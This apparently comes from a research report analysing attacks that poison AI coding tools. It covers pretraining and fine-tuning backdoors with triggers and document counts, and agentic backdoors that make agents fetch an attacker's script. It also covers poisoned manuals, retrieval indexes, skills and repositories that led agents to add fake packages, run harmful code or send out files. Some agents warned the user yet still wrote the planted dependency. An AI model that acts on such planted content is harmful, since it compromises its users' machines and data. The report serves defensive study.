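The researchers had a model write about 120,000 Python scripts and sorted them with CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of vulnerability. They used the scripts to build pairs in which code in the trigger style was followed by a vulnerable completion and code in other layouts by a secure one. They trained a separate poisoned model for each of the five vulnerability types, using between 13,638 and 32,706 examples per model.

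They then asked the poisoned models to fill in missing functions in real scripts. Some scripts used the features in which the vulnerability can occur, and others were chosen at random.

| Vulnerability | Relevant scripts, trigger style | Relevant scripts, no trigger | Random scripts, trigger style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing checks on input | 90.9 | 5.8 | 46.8 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 64.8 | 5.4 | 29.8 |
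| Running outside text as a system command | 80.9 | 3.6 | 30.8 |
| Letting outsiders put scripts into a web page | 95.2 | 9.5 | 83.2 |
| SQL injection | 35.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

*Percentage of completions that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable.*

The original model produced flagged code in at most 5.2 per cent of the relevant scripts, so the poisoned models' rates without the trigger are close to normal for every vulnerability except the web-page one. A flag from CodeQL doesn't prove that anyone could exploit the code. The researchers also used CodeQL to choose the training examples, so the poisoned models may have learned to write the patterns that this particular tool detects.

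The poisoned models were also worse at programming. The original model solved 85.4 per cent of HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, while the poisoned versions solved between 73.8 and 82.9 per cent. Someone who compared the advertised model with the original might notice the larger drops.

Two of the paper's side experiments suggest that an outsider who can only publish code would struggle to copy the attack. The full method trains the model in two rounds. The first uses about 100,000 real scripts to teach it to tell formatting styles apart, and the second adds the poison. Someone who posts files on GitHub can't control the order in which a developer uses them. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues mixed the two sets and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them in one pass, and it behaved almost exactly like the unpoisoned original.

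The researchers also searched 6 million public scripts for naturally vulnerable code and fine-tuned a model on what they found. The rate of missing input checks rose from 3.4 to 38.2 per cent, but the rate of the web-page vulnerability rose only from 0.5 to 2.3 per cent. They found too few cases of command injection to test it. An attacker apparently has to create consistent examples rather than rely on existing vulnerable code.

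### A fixed number of documents

Pretraining is an outsider's best opportunity to poison a model, but researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they learn from more text.

Souly, Davies, Gal and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several universities, tested this assumption in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus, with between 6 and 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup with three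 random seeds, producing 72 pretrained models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A gibberish backdoor is of little use to an attacker, but researchers can measure it right after pretraining. A model at that stage will continue harmful text if prompted with it, so researchers could not detect a backdoor that triggered harmful answers until the model had learned to refuse.

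Souly and colleagues scored the output by perplexity, which measures how surprising each token is given the ones before it. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with increases of more than 200, but wrote normal text without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the 13-billion-parameter model the sums are:

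250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016 per cent

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's normal training data. The share fell by a factor of more than 20 without weakening the attack.

If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs doesn't grow with the corpus, 250 are enough for both the smallest model and the largest. A larger corpus then helps the attacker, because the developer collects from more places where somebody could plant them. The dilution argument assumes instead that every clean document cancels a little of the poison. If an attack needed 0.1 per cent of the corpus, the attacker would have to supply about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

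The reason clean data offers so little protection is less certain. Souly and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on. The trigger's rarity probably matters too, because it leaves few clean examples to compete with the poisoned ones.

The researchers then varied the mixture more finely, using a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from EleutherAI's open Pythia family (no relation to the completion tool). The trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers guess that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned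 data, which would also help explain why small batches suited the attacker in Wang's experiments.

The count mattered most in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summed up the results in a fitted formula:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^b))

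Here n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 to succeed 80 per cent of the time, and about 34, only four more, in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the training set.

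They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to answer in German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the model, mattered more than the amount of clean data. In training sets of 1,000 examples, lowering it from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

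It is unclear how far the pretraining result extends. The largest corpus tested had 260 billion tokens, while The Stack v3 alone has 4.9 trillion, about 19 times as many. Applying the result to today's leading models assumes that a trend observed over a roughly twentyfold increase in data continues for at least another twentyfold. Teaching a model to insert a working vulnerability in the right place could also take many more documents than teaching it to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues say they did not establish whether the result holds for harder behaviours or whether the effect survives later training.

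### Whether the poison survives

After pretraining, developers teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests, and either stage might remove a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found some signs that further training can weaken a backdoor. When they continued pretraining on clean data only, the switch to German gradually became less reliable. They then imitated safety training by giving the models German questions with English answers. This brought the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in the Pythia model, and between 50 and 100 such examples reduced it substantially in GPT-3.5-turbo. However, this test favoured the defender because the new examples taught the exact opposite of the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write such examples.

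Broader training weakened the backdoors less in the style experiment. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned 7-billion-parameter models on 8,000 secure scripts. With the trigger present, the rate of missing input checks stayed at about 98 per cent, and the rate for SQL injection fell from 72.4 to 60.2 per cent. Telling the 32-billion-parameter model to avoid the specific vulnerability also made almost no difference. But those backdoors came from thousands of examples late in training, which requires much more control over the training data than an outsider has.

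In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed poison from pretraining to a working agent. They built models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3, and pretrained each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1 per cent was poison. Every later stage used clean data. The models learned from examples of good answers and tool use, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on command-line tasks. The finished agents could write commands for a computer to run.

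The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time, so they would not have to choose the harm when the model was trained.

Much of the poison looked like technical documentation. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write it as changelogs, forum answers, manual pages and operating instructions on thousands of topics. In one version, each document was a staged conversation in which an agent responded to the trigger with the malicious command. In the other, the text stated the rule as if describing how some system normally worked. Stating the rule worked at least as well as staging conversations for every model size and trigger. It also gives a filter less to detect, since the documents contain no imitation chat logs.

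They compared two triggers. One was a string of characters that never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would already be present on that company's own computers. The backdoor also responded to paths that had not appeared in the poisoned training data.

With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command for 92.7 per cent of test requests. The rate had been 92.0 per cent after the first clean stage and 91.3 per cent after the next, so the later training did almost nothing to remove the behaviour. With the rare string as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5 per cent. On requests without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean agents on tests of general ability.

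Hu and colleagues calculated these success rates by giving the agent 32 attempts at each request and counting a success if at least one contained the command. If all requests were equally susceptible, a rate of only 8 per cent per attempt would produce an overall rate of about 93 per cent (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93). The researchers defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This fairly describes the risk to a company whose agents run all day, but a user making one request faces a lower risk than the reported rates suggest.

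The researchers also used much more poison than 250 documents. A tenth of a per cent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. The attack still succeeded occasionally on the largest model when the researchers cut the share to 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens. That is close to the total in the gibberish experiment, so occasionally triggering a dangerous action may not take vastly more text, though a reliable backdoor of this kind seems to need far more.

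The attack succeeded more often on larger models. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate was 13.1 per cent for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest. This suggests that larger models retain rare associations better. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not test whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays fixed as the corpus grows.

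Ordinary testing before release might not find such a backdoor. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) notes that a trigger can be a combination of circumstances, such as a particular tool, a set of permissions or the content of a web page. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't establish how it will behave in an agent.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment in which model size had the opposite effect. The poison consisted of public discussions that favoured one of two named alternatives. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured alternative by 18.6 percentage points. After the model was trained to follow instructions, 7.4 points of that increase remained, or about 40 per cent. Models with 709 million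 and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent of the effect.

The difference may come from the kind of behaviour involved. A preference can show up in any answer on the subject, so ordinary instruction training may well change it, but a backdoor doesn't show until its trigger appears, so clean examples have little to correct. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in data, tests and training methods. Neither tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the largest commercial models would retain each kind of poison.

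## Experiments with poisoned documentation and repositories read during work

Testing whether an agent follows a poisoned manual takes far fewer resources than testing poisoned training data. A researcher writes the manual, gives the agent an ordinary task and checks the files afterwards, so these experiments can use the commercial models that programmers work with. The researcher usually also makes sure that the agent finds the poisoned page, so in the broadcast formula, most of these results estimate the chance that a tool acts on the material, but not the chance that it fetches it.

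### A guide to a package that did not exist

In March 2026, Mickey Shmueli tested Context Hub, an open-source service that supplies coding agents with manuals for popular programming interfaces. Outside contributors submit the manuals as pull requests, and the service had published more than 1,000 of them. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes the test.

Shmueli wrote one guide to taking payments with Stripe Checkout and another to connecting bank accounts through Plaid Link, which is less widely used. Both looked normal, but each guide's installation commands, import lines and example code included an extra package that did not exist on PyPI. Each guide also contained an instruction to add a rule to the project's CLAUDE.md that made the package mandatory.

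The agent was Claude Code, running three tiers of Anthropic's models, which from smallest to largest are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Shmueli ran each tier at four effort levels, which set how much the model reasons before it acts, and repeated every combination ten times with each guide, for 240 runs. A script then searched for the package's name in the project's dependency list, code and CLAUDE.md.

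| Result and guide | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package in dependency list and code, Plaid | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Package in dependency list and code, Stripe | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Package in CLAUDE.md, Plaid | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Package in CLAUDE.md, Stripe | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Warning in the agent's reply, Plaid | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Warning in the agent's reply, Stripe | 0 | 19 | 9 |

*Number of runs out of 40.*

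Haiku wrote the dependency in all 80 runs and never warned about it. Sonnet wrote it in 35 of 80, and more reasoning seemed to help. It wrote the dependency in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort levels and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. Opus never wrote it, but a common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials, puts the highest plausible rate at about 4 per cent. That rate could still affect many people if the manual is widely read.

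No malicious code ran in these tests, because the package did not exist. A real attacker would register the name on PyPI and wait for developers to install their project's dependencies.

Opus did less well with the instruction file. In 15 of 40 Stripe runs, it left the package out of the code but recorded it in CLAUDE.md as a project dependency. Later agents and copies of the project inherit that entry, so the poisoning can spread even after someone corrects the original guide.

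Shmueli's script restored a clean CLAUDE.md before every run, so no agent worked from an altered copy. The test therefore doesn't show whether the planted rule would make a later Opus session install the package the first session left out, although LAP describes this onward spread as proven.

Opus was also much less likely to warn about the package in the Stripe guide. LAP suggests that an extra package seems more plausible for a service that already has many. The two guides also differed in structure, so the test can't show whether this explains the difference.

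A warning did not always stop the action, since an agent can edit files and also write a warning in its reply. LAP reports that some sessions contained both an explicit warning and a poisoned dependency list, though such sessions may have been uncommon. In Sonnet's Plaid runs, the numbers of warnings and poisoned lists add up to exactly ten at every effort level, which would also happen if Sonnet always did one or the other. For CLAUDE.md, the numbers of warnings and altered files add up to 11 in four of Sonnet's eight groups of ten runs, so Sonnet must have warned about the package and still written it into the file at least four times.

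Shmueli develops LAP, a rival service that builds its documentation from official specifications, and so has a commercial, or at least professional, interest in the result. The test also favoured the attack, because the agent had standing instructions to look up documentation before writing code and to follow its setup steps. An agent that added the package was therefore partly doing what it had been told. LAP names the model tiers but not their versions.

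Shmueli served the guides from a local copy and didn't upload them to the live service, so the experiment doesn't show whether Context Hub's maintainers would have accepted them. The evidence on that point is indirect. LAP found that three proposed security fixes had gone unreviewed while maintainers merged documentation within hours.

### A flaw in a service that many tools share

The "custom rules" flaw in Context7, which Noma Labs named ContextCrush, was similar but easier to exploit, because no maintainer had to approve what an attacker submitted.

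Infosecurity Magazine reports that the service has about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million npm downloads. It probably has far fewer users than downloads, because npm counts repeated and automated downloads. Upstash, which operates the service, started work on the problem the day after Noma Labs disclosed it. The fix filters the rules before the service passes them on.

VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates the flaw as medium, at 6.4 out of 10, though Infosecurity Magazine called it critical. The score is based on no damage to Context7 itself and high damage to the systems connected to it. It leaves out how many people use the service, which is the main reason to worry about a shared source. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) dates the public vulnerability record to 18 August, almost six months after the fix.

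Noma Labs showed that planted rules could work but did not show how often they would. Controlled experiments on retrieval have measured success rates, but for simpler tools.

### Poisoned examples in a search index

Many coding tools retrieve short passages from a database instead of opening a whole manual. The tool converts the user's request and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model the few passages closest to the request. An attacker has to get the poisoned passage into those few and then get the model to use it.

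In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tried to make models import a package of the attacker's choice instead of a well-known one. They built databases of code examples in Python, Rust and JavaScript, then added text to documents about a popular library to raise their search ranking and to recommend the substitute package. They tuned this text using small models on their own machines and one set of programming questions, then tested it on other models with questions they had held back. They counted an attack as successful only if the substitute appeared in an import statement in the answer.

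| Library replaced | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | 67.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| pandas (Python) | 36.0 | 38.4 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| requests (Python) | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| regex (Rust) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| scraper (Rust) | 63.3 | 67.3 | 46.9 | 95.9 |
| uuid (JavaScript) | 10.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

*Attack success rate in per cent, for a selection of libraries and models.*

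In their summary, Ye and colleagues report success rates of over 50 per cent for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn. Of the six models they targeted, only GPT-4o-mini exceeded 50 per cent for matplotlib. They tried five substitute names for seaborn, and only one, which contained the word "malware", succeeded more than half the time, on two of the six models. The seaborn rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 questions.

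Misspelt names, the traditional way to trick people into installing the wrong package, worked poorly on the models, and Ye and colleagues think this is because the models corrected the spelling. Names that sounded like an improved version of the real package usually worked better.

These results also show why mixing poisoned documents with many clean ones offers little protection in retrieval. The model sees only the search results, not the whole database. For matplotlib, the poisoned documents made up only 0.15 per cent of the database but took, on average, more than seven of the ten places in the results. The attack began to work when Ye and colleagues had poisoned about 3 per cent of the documents that mentioned matplotlib, or 0.01 per cent of the database.

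The number of poisoned passages that reached the model may also explain much of the difference in success rates between languages. In the attack on Rust's scraper library, which had the highest rates, more than nine of the ten retrieved passages were poisoned. In the JavaScript attacks, fewer than three were, even though poisoned documents made up a larger share of that database. Ye and colleagues instead attribute the low JavaScript rates to the many ways to import a package in that language.

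An attacker can also use retrieval to spread insecure code. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) took 85 working functions in Java and C, added a chosen vulnerability to each, and wrote comments that falsely described the code as secure. They added these functions to 12,053 ordinary entries, with only one poisoned function for each task they expected a user to request. All 85 appeared in the top three results for the matching request.

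| Model | Insecure code, no defence | Insecure code, with security advice in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 | 34 |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 | 51 |

*Number of requests out of 85 for which the model's answer contained the chosen vulnerability.*

The test design helps explain the near-perfect retrieval, since each request described the exact task for which the researchers had built a poisoned function. Rephrasing the requests made little difference. Every poisoned function still reached the top three, and Code Llama reproduced the vulnerability in 78 cases instead of 79.

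Poisoned code seems to work better when it is written for a particular task. Gadey and colleagues' functions succeeded 97 per cent of the time on Code Llama, compared with 67 per cent in earlier work that had planted existing vulnerable code, on the four types of vulnerability that both studies covered. Tran and colleagues also found that, in training data, code they had created for the purpose worked better than flawed code they had found.

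These rates can't be applied directly to current commercial tools. Ye and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and Gadey and colleagues used small open models with reasoning turned off. A stronger model might notice and fix the flaw.

### Skills and their code examples

Retrieved code does harm only when it is run, and an agent may run it immediately. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* with 1,070 malicious skills, which a language model had generated from 81 examples written by security experts. They put the harmful steps inside the code samples and configuration templates in each skill's documentation, then gave the agent a routine request to process a file with the skill.

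Their central finding is that agents treat code examples in documentation as trusted reference implementations. Copying an official example is normally right, and an agent that rewrote every example from scratch would make more mistakes. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but a line in a configuration template doesn't look like a request. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 never carried out the harmful step in 1,070 trials when the researchers wrote it as an explicit instruction, but did so 25 times when they placed it in an example.

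| Agent | Model | Wrote harmful code but did not run it | Ran it | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| OpenHands | Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 6.4 | 27.1 | 10.1 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5 | 25.5 | 64.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 61.0 |
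| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 4.2 | 6.5 |

*Percentage of 1,070 malicious skills. In the remaining cases, the agent refused or its software blocked the task.*

Qu and colleagues' headline range of 11.6 to 33.5 per cent combines the first two columns of results. The agents ran the harmful code in 2.3 to 27.1 per cent of trials. The difference matters because a user could still catch code that the agent has only written.

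The technical failures also distort some of the rates. Codex failed in 61 per cent of trials for reasons unrelated to security, such as timeouts. In trials without such failures, Codex ran the harmful code about 10 per cent of the time, and MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands did so about 72 per cent of the time.

The software around the model had a large effect on how often it ran harmful code. GLM-4.7 did so 26 times in Claude Code, which reviews permissions and restricts access to files, and 290 times in OpenHands, which relies on the model's own training.

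The surrounding software seems to matter even for a well-trained model. The number of skills whose harmful code Sonnet ran rose from 25 in Claude Code to 115 in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that strong safety training makes the surrounding software nearly redundant, because only five of the skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. Most of the additional cases must have been skills for which Sonnet had already written the harmful code in Claude Code without running it.

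The most successful attacks looked like routine setup. Changes to configuration files and package sources accounted for 18 of Sonnet's 25 executions in Claude Code. Only one skill got all three models to run its code there. Its few lines made Python's installer accept packages from an additional source controlled by the attacker. Installing a package later would complete the attack, perhaps long after the user had deleted the skill.

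The models often failed on different skills. In Claude Code, each of the three models wrote or ran harmful code for 13 to 21 per cent of the skills, but only 1.6 per cent of the skills affected all three. A malicious skill that works against users of one model may therefore do nothing to users of another. All these rates apply only after the user has installed the skill and the agent has loaded it. They don't measure how many malicious skills are in registries.

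### Four tasks in the same poisoned repositories

An agent can also come across poisoned content in an ordinary repository, as in CIPR, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues that produced the rates of 45.5 per cent for running tests and 8.6 per cent for fixing bugs. Zhu and colleagues kept the attacker's aim fixed and varied what the user did, whereas most researchers vary the attack.

One experiment used 20 popular repositories, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. In each one, the researchers planted a command to send a file from the agent's machine to a mock server. In half the runs, the command was in a file that the task normally involves, and in the other half, that file called a separate script containing the command.

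The experiment used four tasks: setting up the project, running its tests, fixing a reported bug and adding a requested feature. The user worded each request plainly or in one of three vaguer styles. The agent had no additional instructions, ordinary skills and rules, or the same skills and rules plus security directives. These options give 48 combinations (4 × 4 × 3), each tried with 20 repositories and two ways of planting the command, for a total of 1,920 runs.

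An attack counted as successful if the mock server received the file. Separately, a language model classified the record of each run by whether the agent had warned about the planted code or refused to run it. Its classifications agreed well with those of human reviewers on 192 sampled runs.

| Task | Attack succeeded (95% interval) | Agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5 (41.1–50.0) | 9.4 |
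| Set up the project | 24.9 (21.2–28.9) | 34.9 |
| Add a feature | 14.8 (11.9–18.2) | 1.5 |
| Fix a bug | 8.6 (6.4–11.5) | 1.3 |

*Percentage of about 480 runs per task, using Codex with GPT-5.4.*

Zhu and colleagues describe the difference between tasks as up to 4.5-fold, but the rates they report, 45.5 and 8.6 per cent, differ by a factor of about 5.3. In the runs without additional skills or rules, the rates were 44.7 and 4.4 per cent, about a tenfold difference.

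Running the tests is the riskiest task partly because it executes the poisoned file directly, which a bug fix may never do. The agent raised an alert in only 1.3 per cent of the bug-fix runs, so greater caution doesn't explain the attack's low success rate on that task.

A second reason may be that the agent inspects configuration files during setup but treats test files as something to run, as Zhu and colleagues argue. In the runs without additional skills or rules, the agent opened the poisoned file less often when running tests (72.3 per cent) than when setting up the project (86.4 per cent). But when it opened the file, the attack succeeded in 51.3 per cent of test runs and 26.4 per cent of setup runs.

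In one example, the agent worked on axios, a widely used JavaScript library. During setup, it found a suspicious command in the project's configuration and warned the user before running anything. When asked to run the tests and "make sure they pass", it opened the poisoned test file but concentrated on what the wording encouraged, repeatedly fixing errors and rerunning the tests to get them to pass.

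The researchers planted the command in a configuration file for the setup task and in a test file for the other three, so the agent's behaviour may have depended on the kind of file as well as the task. Comparing running tests with fixing bugs avoids this problem, since the command was in a test file both times.

Some attacks succeeded without the agent ever opening the poisoned file. The rates for test runs imply that this happened about 7.6 per cent of the time:

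44.7 − (72.3% × 51.3) ≈ 7.6

A test command can load many files that the agent has never read. Better judgement about suspicious text would not help in these cases, because the model has not seen what the files contain.

### Security rules and vague requests

The security directives told agents, for example, not to execute unverified code and to ask before making network requests. Adding them to ordinary skills and rules raised the alert rate from 10.1 to 14.8 per cent. The attack success rate fell from 25.5 to 22.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. With no additional skills or rules, the attack success rate was 22.6 per cent.

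Zhu and colleagues suggest that the alerts often came too late. An agent can run a test suite, notice a strange network request in the output and report it, but by then the file has left the machine. The rule improves the agent's report but doesn't prevent the theft. As with Sonnet's warnings about the invented package, the alert is useful only if something stops the action until the user has read it.

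The security directives may have helped modestly with setup, even though the average result doesn't show it. Averaged over the four styles of wording, they reduced successful attacks during setup from about 26 to 19 per cent and raised alerts from 31 to 43 per cent. For bug fixes, successful attacks rose slightly, from about 10 to 12 per cent. Each of these figures comes from about 160 runs, so neither change is firm evidence. Still, it would make sense for the directives to help most where the agent reads a file before running it.

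The effect of vague wording is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues sorted 635 real requests from social media screenshots into 15 styles, then had a language model rewrite the tasks in three of those styles. Very short, underspecified requests lowered the attack success rate from 25.8 to 20.5 per cent. Typing errors made little difference. They chose the three styles that stood out most in a preliminary experiment, so the effect of wording may be smaller for typical requests.

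The paper gives two contradictory explanations for the effect of short requests. In presenting the main results, it suggests that an agent with little guidance explores the project more thoroughly and comes across the poison. In the case studies, it argues that the agent does less work and stops before reaching the poison.

The second explanation fits the data better. If agents had discovered the poison more often, the alert rate should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 12.7 to 10.6 per cent. The agents also opened the poisoned file about as often as before. In one matched pair of runs on QMK, a keyboard firmware project, the agent used 52 tool calls and six test commands after a plain request, but 37 tool calls and two test commands after a short one.

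However, the QMK example is a feature request, and short requests did not make attacks on feature requests less successful overall. The reduction came from setup, where the attack success rate fell from about 29 to 13 per cent, and from running tests, where it fell from 51 to 42 per cent. A single feature request can't explain the reductions in those other tasks. A vague request is also a poor safety measure if it works by making the agent leave part of the job undone.

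### Other agents and newer models

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment without additional skills or rules on three other combinations of agent and model.

| Agent and model | All tasks | Running tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 22.6 | 44.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 41.9 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 7.7 | 13.1 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6 | 12.2 |

*Attack success rate in per cent.*

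Running tests had the highest success rate in every combination, although in OpenCode it was barely higher than setup. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made almost no difference overall. Using GPT-5.4 in OpenCode instead of Codex cut the rate by about two-thirds, which again suggests that the software around the model matters.

Some of the apparent resistance may come from agents that failed to do the work, since an agent that gives up before running the tests will look safe in an experiment like this one. According to the benchmark's automatic check, OpenCode completed about a fifth of its tasks, and Claude Code completed none of its 610. The check may be unreliable, though, because Zhu and colleagues report a completion rate of 64.3 per cent for the first Codex runs in one place and 36.8 per cent in another.

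All the agents could also act without asking for approval, as some people let them, so the rates don't apply to a user who reads and approves every command.

*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks using automatically poisoned repositories still succeed against commercial agents. The study tested twelve models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and the GLM family, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, but not GPT-6 Astra.

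## Tests of public models for harmful links and invented packages

In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT to write a script for buying cryptocurrency tokens. ChatGPT's first attempts were harmless. When the user added that the script had to buy from a particular trading platform, ChatGPT wrote code that sent the private key of the user's wallet to an outside service. Anyone with that key controls the money. The user fixed errors in the script over several rounds with ChatGPT's help, then ran it. Within 30 minutes, a thief had emptied the wallet of about $2,500.

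Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scam2Prompt* how the service probably got into the answer. The trading platform was genuine but had no official way for programs to trade on it, so scammers offered their own. They posted documentation containing the same key terms as the user's request on GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium. A legitimate service never asks for a private key, because users can approve a transaction on their own computer without revealing the key. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues found the operation still running under a slightly different domain.

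### Auditing models with known scams

To find out whether the theft was an isolated case, Chen and colleagues tested models already in public use. Unlike the researchers who ran the controlled training experiments, they did not plant anything in the training data.

The researchers started from two public lists of scam addresses with about 307,000 entries. Many of the sites were dead, but 28,570 pages were still readable. They gave the text of each page to a language model, which wrote short programming requests related to the page's subject. They then sent the requests to four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, and extracted every web address from the programs the models wrote. Three independent detectors, including Google Safe Browsing, checked the addresses. A program counted as malicious if any detector flagged any address in it. The models could not search the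 web, so each address had to come from the request or from the model itself.

The four models wrote about 1.06 million programs in response to 265,114 requests. On average, 4.24 per cent of the programs were malicious. The rate ranged from 3.19 to 5.94 per cent, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code.

The rate of one answer in 24 containing a scam link comes entirely from requests based on scam pages, so programmers shouldn't expect the same rate in ordinary use. The model that wrote the requests had instructions to use several of a page's keywords so that the request would lead to that exact page, and some requests named the scam site. Of the 3,150 requests for which all four models wrote malicious code, 1,991 mentioned a known scam address, which a model could have copied. The count also isn't weighted by harm, so a script that collects prices from a fake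 shop counts the same as one that hands over a private key.

The other 1,159 requests are more worrying, because they named no scam site and all four models still produced a malicious link. If each model made this mistake independently 4.24 per cent of the time, all four would be expected to make it on fewer than one request in the whole audit:

265,114 × 0.0424⁴ ≈ 0.9

The three companies that made the models collect their data separately, so the models most likely fail together because they all learned from the same harmful pages. Some subjects attract more scams than others, which would also make the models fail together more often.

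### A harder test for newer models

Chen and colleagues then built a stress test from the requests on which all four models had failed. They took the 1,159 that named no scam site and a random 400 of those that did, then removed 182 that did not really call for code. They gave the remaining 1,377 to seven models released in 2025.

| Model | Malicious, share of all requests | Malicious, share of completed programs | Requests refused |
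|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9 | 22.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3 | 37.8 | 8.4 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4 | 45.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 0.9 |

*Percentages for 1,377 requests that had already caught four older models.*

The range of 12.9 to 47.3 per cent is a poor guide to how often these models produce scam links in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only requests on which four models had failed, about half a per cent of the original set. They warn against reading the results as everyday rates.

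GPT-4o's results show how much this selection matters. The test included only requests that GPT-4o had already failed, 1,377 in all. When Chen and colleagues ran the model on them again about two months later, it failed on only 50 per cent. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime. Chance may also explain part of the drop, because a model's answers can vary between runs and the researchers had selected its failures from a single run.

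Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely by refusing to answer. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, it wrote malicious code 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5 25.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. All seven models are at least a generation old by the end of 2026, so the ranking may no longer hold.

### Guardrails and web search

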